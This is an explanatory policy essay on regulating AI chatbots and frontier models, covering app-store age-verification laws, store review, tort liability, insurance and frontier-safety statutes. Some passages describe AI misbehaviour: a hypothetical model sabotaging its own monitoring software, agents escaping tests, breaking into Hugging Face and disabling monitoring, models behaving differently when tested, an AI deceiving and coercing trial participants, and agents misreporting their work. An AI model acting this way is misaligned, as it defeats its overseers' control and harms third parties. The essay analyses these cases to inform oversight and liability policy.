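Suppose a 14-year-old in Texas opens an app-store account and tries to download a general chatbot. The store identifies her as a younger teenager and asks her father to approve the download. It must show him the app's age rating, the content that led to it and how the app uses personal data. If he approves, the developer learns that she is between 13 and 15 and that a parent has consented.

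The developer must then check the signal, use the information only for purposes such as safety settings and legal compliance, and delete it once the check is complete. The act does not require the chatbot to treat her differently from an adult. A developer that wants to keep giving her a teenager's version may have to ask the store for her age again, because it is unclear how much of the information the developer may keep.

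The same download works as follows under each law:

| Law | In force | What happens when she downloads the chatbot | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Since 28 May 2026, during the appeal | A parent must approve it | She is 13 to 15, and a parent consented |
| Alabama | From 1 January 2027, unless a court blocks it | A parent must approve it | The same |
| California (AB 1043) | From 1 January 2027 | She can download it without a parent's approval | She is 13 to 15, if her parent entered her age correctly |
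| Utah | From 6 May 2027 | A parent must approve it | The same as in Texas |
| Louisiana | From 1 July 2027 | A parent must approve it | The same as in Texas |

Texas told Judge Pitman that its law applies only to new accounts, so a girl who already had one could download the chatbot as before. Utah's legislature has extended its law to existing accounts and pre-installed apps (KSL, *Why America's biggest companies gave up the fight*, 2026). In Utah and Louisiana, a developer can also ask the stores to block minors from its app (FPF, *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts*, 2026). That option makes it even easier for companies to exclude teenagers instead of protecting them.

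California's law has the strongest consequences, even though its age check is the weakest. Under AB 1043, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing her age range wherever she uses the app, so it can't treat her as an adult when she logs in on a laptop. From July 2027, that knowledge will trigger the main duties under Adam's Law, including the limits on memory and flattery. The other four acts give the father a veto, but they don't regulate how the app talks to her if he approves it thinking it is a homework helper.

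### Store review as private regulation

An age rating mostly reflects what the developer tells the store. Apple asks developers how often their apps contain content such as violence, sexual material or medical information, and calculates a rating from 4+ to 18+. Google uses an international questionnaire that produces a separate rating for each region. Apple tells developers to include what an AI assistant might produce, which they can only estimate. The questions are mainly about kinds of content, and a chatbot can flatter a lonely teenager without producing any of those kinds.

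Parents may not pay much attention to ratings. Fazlullah and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of children under 13 said they used apps or social media rated for teenagers, and almost 45% used apps rated 17+ or 18+. The consent laws could reduce this use by making a parent approve each download, but only if the ratings are informative.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October object to the age ratings it claimed for ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms let children use ChatGPT from 13, with a parent's permission until 18. The states will find it easier to attack the questionnaire answers behind a rating than the rating itself. If OpenAI told a store that self-harm content was rare while its own tests showed otherwise, a court could compare that answer with the test results. If OpenAI answered honestly and the questionnaire missed the danger, the questionnaire is mostly at fault. Texas's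 law similarly penalises a developer that knowingly misrepresents a rating but protects one that applies widely adopted industry standards in good faith.

Since November 2025, Apple's App Store has required apps to get users' permission before sharing their personal data with another company's AI. Apps that offer chatbots must also restrict underage users' access to any chatbot that exceeds the app's age rating. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent prohibited material and let users report offensive output without leaving the app. User reporting works well for abusive images but poorly for sycophancy, because users who enjoy it may not report it.

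In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the problem. Neither company removed them. But NBC News reported in April that Apple had privately found both apps in breach of its rules, rejected an update to Grok as inadequate and warned that it could remove the app.

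If Apple's account is right, the threat of removal led to changes while regulators were still opening investigations. The episode also shows how little the public learns about such enforcement. For three months, parents could see only that Grok was still in the store, and xAI's competitors couldn't tell what standard Apple had applied. Apple and Google act more openly against small developers. In the same month, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of "nudify" apps in each store, and Apple removed 28 of them.

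### Whether a store could check alignment

A store reviewer tests an app before release, usually within a day or two of submission. A chatbot app is little more than a text box connected to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace the model without submitting anything to the store. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update this way in April 2025. Apple restricts apps from downloading code that changes their features, but a new model's replies are text rather than code.

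Texas's law comes close to requiring new parental consent when a developer replaces an app's AI model. A parent must consent again after a "significant" change, including one that "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of the app, which a new model could easily do. But the developer's duty to notify the store applies to changes in its terms of service or privacy policy, and a developer can replace a model without changing either. If the law were read more broadly, so that parents received a request with every new model, they would soon approve the requests without reading them.

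A store could instead test the live chatbot at regular intervals. Suppose an update raises the share of test conversations with sycophantic replies from 10% to 15%. To detect that change by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change), a tester would need about 700 conversations with each version. Software could run these cheaply and use another model to grade them. It would be harder to choose a pass mark and to prevent developers from recognising the test accounts. The conversations would also have to be long, like those in *DelusionEval*.

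The stores would probably do better to check that somebody else had done the testing. Apple and Google already require gambling apps to be licensed, so they don't have to inspect the odds themselves. They could similarly require a chatbot's developer to provide test results from an independent laboratory and report each change of model. No such licence exists yet for chatbots, and a store can't create a trustworthy one alone.

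### Britain's plan for devices

On 8 September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, committed the British government to legislation that would make major technology companies build protections for children into devices, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). The aim is to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. Apple and Google had offered to make sharing such images harder, but Nandy said their proposals didn't match the scale of the problem. She said the government would reconsider whether it needed a law if the companies solved the problem first.

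The protection would be on by default, and only adults who had proved their age could turn it off. It would cover the camera and other companies' apps, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). It could therefore block a nude image from a chatbot on a child's phone even if the store had approved the app. It wouldn't stop an adult from using a chatbot to make a nude image of that child.

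The same method would work poorly for sycophancy. Software on a phone can recognise nudity from a single picture, but it would have to monitor a teenager's conversations for weeks to detect that a chatbot was reinforcing her delusions. Few parents would want Apple or Google to do that, and the software would make many mistakes.

### Where the gate ends

If the Texan father refuses, his daughter can open the same chatbot in her phone's browser. Texas places duties on developers only for apps they distribute through an app store, and its definition of a mobile device covers phones and tablets but probably not ordinary laptops. California's law also covers computers, but its signal goes to apps, not websites. In July, California legislators dropped a wider version of AB 1856 that, according to Alajaji (2026) in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, would have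 threatened people's privacy and speech "just to browse the internet".

When a small company's app uses a frontier developer's model through a programming interface, the app store sends the age signal to the small company. Texas forbids app developers to share the personal data they receive this way. The frontier developer may therefore never learn that a 14-year-old is using its model, although it may be the only company able to retrain the model.

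Consumer app stores usually don't handle software that an employer installs on office computers or models that people download from websites such as Hugging Face. A store might distribute an app for running such models, but a parent couldn't tell from the app's rating which model a child would load into it.

App-store controls are even less relevant to AI agents. An adult can start an agent from a phone after a single age check, and the agent then runs on remote servers, where it may exceed its permissions or misreport what it has done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need an app. Nor can a store review a covertly misaligned model that its developer uses internally and doesn't distribute.

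### The case for and against

The strongest practical argument for regulating through app stores is that there are few of them. A state can supervise two large companies much more easily than thousands of developers. A family can also prove a child's age once instead of sending identity documents to every chatbot company, which may be better for privacy.

But adults who open new accounts in Texas also have to verify their age before they can download any app, even a newspaper's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects even to California's lighter version on speech and privacy grounds in Tsukayama (2026), *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*. The speech objection is weaker against California's law because it doesn't require proof of age or a parent's permission. The App Association (2026) argues in a brief that Texas's law shifts costs and liability onto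 small developers.

The concentration of power is more worrying if the stores begin to judge the safety of AI models as well as check users' ages. Google would be deciding whether competitors of its own Gemini were safe enough to sell, and Apple would have a financial interest in its decisions because it takes a commission on many of the subscriptions affected. xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the App Store favoured ChatGPT. A store's safety decisions would lead to many more such lawsuits unless the store published its reasons and let developers appeal to an independent reviewer.

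Competition law may also make app-store rules less effective. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, partly to reduce the power that makes Apple a convenient enforcer. As more people use those stores, removing an app from Apple's will achieve less, and regulators will have more companies to supervise.

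## Failures before release and harms too large to compensate

App stores can't review a model that its developer never distributes, and the other legal tools also work poorly for such a model. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for any harm so large that no company could pay for it. Legislators have begun writing separate laws for frontier developers, while some scholars think a modified tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) could address much of the problem.

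### A model with no users

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write the software that monitors its AI agents. Training has given the model a goal nobody intended, and it leaves a small flaw in the software that would let later agents work unobserved. Reviewers miss the flaw, and the model appears to be doing excellent work.

Design codes and the Online Safety Act don't apply, because the model has no users and has written only computer code. A private plaintiff has no injury to sue over yet. California could sue over OpenAI's escaped agents without an injured plaintiff, but Hugging Face had noticed those agents breaking into its systems. If a model does its damage inside its developer's systems, outsiders may see no sign of it.

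Social media regulators rarely lacked outside witnesses, because parents, teachers and doctors could see what was happening to children. When a failure happens inside an AI developer, only the staff and the monitoring software can detect it, and in this example the model wrote the monitoring software.

A model that behaves well only during tests is a wider problem, because its developer could release it without noticing anything wrong. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the o3 model not to take covert actions. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and they found that this made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

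This weakens most remedies that rely on testing, including risk assessments under Adam's Law, audits under the Digital Services Act, and a plaintiff's attempt to show that a safer model would have replied differently. An inspector would also need records of the model's ordinary work and, ideally, tools for examining its internal computations. When a model has no users, the social media laws give outsiders little access to either.

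### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making people take care. Liability makes them pay after they cause harm, and regulation tells them beforehand what to do. He identified four conditions that determine which works better.

Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them, because the companies can choose the cheapest precautions. AI developers know far more about their models than any government. This knowledge gap narrows if a model hides its behaviour from its developer, and an agency that received incident reports from every company might understand rare failures better than any single company.

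Liability is also usually cheaper to administer than regulation, since courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to supervise everyone. The savings matter a great deal when there are millions of drivers to supervise, but much less for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train the models.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when it might never be sued. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Sabotaged code could fail long after the model that wrote it has been retired, and a company that suffers a break-in may never learn whose AI agent was responsible.

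By these conditions, liability suits many sycophancy cases reasonably well. A large developer can afford to compensate a harmed user, and the chat logs record what the model wrote. Liability is much less suited to a rare catastrophe, especially one that begins with an unreleased model. Shavell thought that neither liability nor regulation was adequate alone and that society should generally use both.

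### The insolvency problem

Suppose that training and using a new model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer a reason to account for only a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and halves the risk, saving society an expected $5 billion. It reduces the developer's expected liability by only $500 million, so a developer that cared only about liability would skip it. Larger compensation awards wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay the original award.

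These figures overstate what the developer could pay in damages. Its market value would probably collapse after such a disaster, and much of that value lies in staff and know-how that creditors can't sell. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, adds that nobody can bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, while many of the start-ups would plausibly go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if their investors didn't panic. Trout concludes that overconfident founders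 and the race for market share are bigger problems for the industry than insolvency. That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but every developer would be judgment-proof against a $10 trillion one.

### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer can't pay for the largest catastrophes after they happen, so *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk earlier. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

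In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from the staff. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. For the 1-in-1,000 risk of $10 trillion in harm, the same method gives a charge of $10 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay.

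Weil would combine this with strict liability. In a negligence case, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, not building the system doesn't count as one. Courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Training frontier models is probably uncommon enough to qualify, but the doctrine also requires a high risk of physical harm, so it would be a better fit for a model that might help make a bioweapon than for one that might steal data.

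The legal obstacles are serious. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, and judges dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. The Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the lawsuit.

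Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute can't override the Constitution. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty that the developer pays to the state. Courts would apply a different constitutional test to that penalty.

The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate. If the jurors in the clinical trial case put it at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 500, the punitive damages fall from $2 billion to $10 million. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must make it earlier and with less information. That is a fair point about how strict a rule should be, but a rule requiring better containment could be sensible across a wide range of estimates, while the size of an award depends on the exact one.

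However, an award of $2 billion makes the developer bear the full expected cost only if a system this dangerous always produces a case like the clinical trial. If such a system produces one only half the time, the award would have to be $4 billion.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that near-miss damages can't deter catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller harms. A covertly misaligned model might cause such a catastrophe, since a capable model could avoid the small offences that would reveal its misalignment. Even when there is a warning, it may not give anyone grounds to sue. OpenAI reported agents disabling its monitoring, but nobody can claim damages for that unless the agents also injured someone.

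Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the chance of a large one. Weil considers this a real danger and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer would have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to insure at an affordable price, or find investors willing to put up the capital instead. The requirement could begin before training, based on the capabilities the developer expects. It would then be one of the few liability proposals that take effect before release, and it would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect how the developer uses the model internally.

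Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Insurers counter this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them and refusing to cover bad practices. Trout predicts that a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits, such as $100 million, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, just as most existing policies probably exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries that had no reason to restrain them.

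Trout prefers to require insurance only from the few frontier developers and only for named catastrophic risks, with limits of at least $2 billion and no self-insurance. Insurers suggested that they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6–10% of the limit. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. Governments would therefore have to push developers to form a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, or force insurance companies to share the risk. The American nuclear industry has used similar arrangements. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the company didn't fund the research.

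A $2 billion limit also caps the insurer's loss. The insurer's expected payout on the 1-in-1,000 risk of a $10 trillion disaster is $2 million, while society's expected loss is $10 billion. The insurer therefore has little reason to try to prevent that disaster in particular. The scheme would still help if the precautions that prevent $2 billion accidents also prevent much larger ones. That is plausible for containment, since stronger barriers stop both small and large escapes, but less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage.

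*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, is more pessimistic because of the record of cyber insurance, where insurers have far more claims to learn from. Insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes, and they can't detect a hidden goal any better than the developer can. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge premiums for disasters that no private insurer will cover. This would work much like a tax on risk, and the officials setting it would face the same problem as Weil's jurors.

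### Statutes written for frontier developers

California, New York and the European Union have laws that start from the developer rather than the user. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks. In California these are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control. The EU's AI Act uses its broader concept of systemic risk. The table compares their main provisions:

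| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Much the same | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Duties before release | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Much the same | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect it from theft |
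| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | The framework must cover it | Disputed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

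SB 53 comes closest to covering the model that sabotages its monitoring software. It requires a developer to report an incident in which a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. It applies even if no one has been injured and the model has no users and hasn't been released. The state also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which matters when they may be the only witnesses.

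But the developer can't report a deception it hasn't discovered. Some known incidents also fall outside the definition. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that went further, banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law still sets a faster reporting deadline than California's, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

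The state penalties are far too small to deter the developer in the insolvency example, which would have saved $2 billion by skipping a precaution. A European fine could be much larger. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, still less than the precaution costs. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, which may matter more to a developer than any fine. The state laws are mainly useful because they produce information and turn published safety policies into enforceable commitments.

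### The EU dispute over testing

The European Commission is trying to apply the AI Act to agents that escaped during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general models, found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

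The difficulty is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities, and that legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the office won't enforce the law during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

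The official's distinction makes practical sense, but it isn't in the exemption, which depends on when an activity takes place, not where its effects are felt. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't easily cover an accidental escape.

The Commission has a better argument under the duty to assess systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's "development". Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company that already sells a frontier model in Europe has continuing duties for that model, so it might have to consider the dangers of testing modified versions. The argument is harder to make for an entirely new model. The act's preamble says that models with systemic risk "should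 always be subject to the relevant obligations", but a preamble can't override an exemption in the act itself.

Even if the Commission wins on the official's theory, the model that sabotages its monitoring software won't fall under the law until something escapes. Euronews reported that the Commission's scientific advisers already fear many incidents go unreported.

### Proposals in Britain and the United States

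In October 2026, the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, order the companies to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Such a power would not depend on content and users, as the Online Safety Act does. Smith opposes the clause, arguing that Britain relies on foreign models and that regulation already delays access to them. She cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The debate on the clause was due on 26 October.

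*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

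The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of these proposals with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment", as Hashim and colleagues put it. This addresses internal use much more directly than the state laws do. A model that recognises tests might deceive the evaluators, but they could also get access to the company's logs and talk to its engineers.

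The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Politico, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Requiring an imminent risk protects developers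 from orders based on speculation, but it would make the power hard to use against a model whose goals nobody can observe.

### Why general tort law still matters

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, with regulation filling the gaps. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Giving regulation the main role is more convincing for catastrophic risks from unreleased models, because liability depends too heavily on solvent defendants and visible warnings. But the gaps are large enough that general tort law would still have a substantial role.

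Many serious harms fall below the frontier statutes' thresholds. An agent that caused $900 million in damage would not meet California's financial test for a catastrophe, and companion apps that run on small models fall below the computing thresholds. Victims also need compensation, but the penalties under SB 53 go to the state. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, yet California's complaint relies on the older laws of unfair competition and public nuisance.

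Tort law can also give developers a reason to do more than a statute requires, which the statute itself gives them little legal reason to do. Under strict liability, a developer benefits from any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. Weil argues that this is particularly important in AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe, so a regulator can't just write down the right precautions. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, so a developer that complies can still be found negligent.

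Some legislators also want to strengthen this part of the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Bystanders would benefit most because, unlike users, they never agreed to take any risk.

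The main objection is that developers would face both regulators and juries, who might demand different things. A company could follow an approved safety plan and still lose a lawsuit over it. Congress has sometimes accepted this objection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred a patient's claims over its design, because the statute expressly overrode state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a suit over a prescription drug's warning label, because Congress had not expressly overridden state requirements for those drugs.

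Whether AI lawsuits survive could therefore depend on the wording of a federal bill. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. The three main proposals now leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But a promise to preserve state statutes doesn't necessarily protect ordinary negligence and product claims, so a careful bill would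 mention those claims explicitly.
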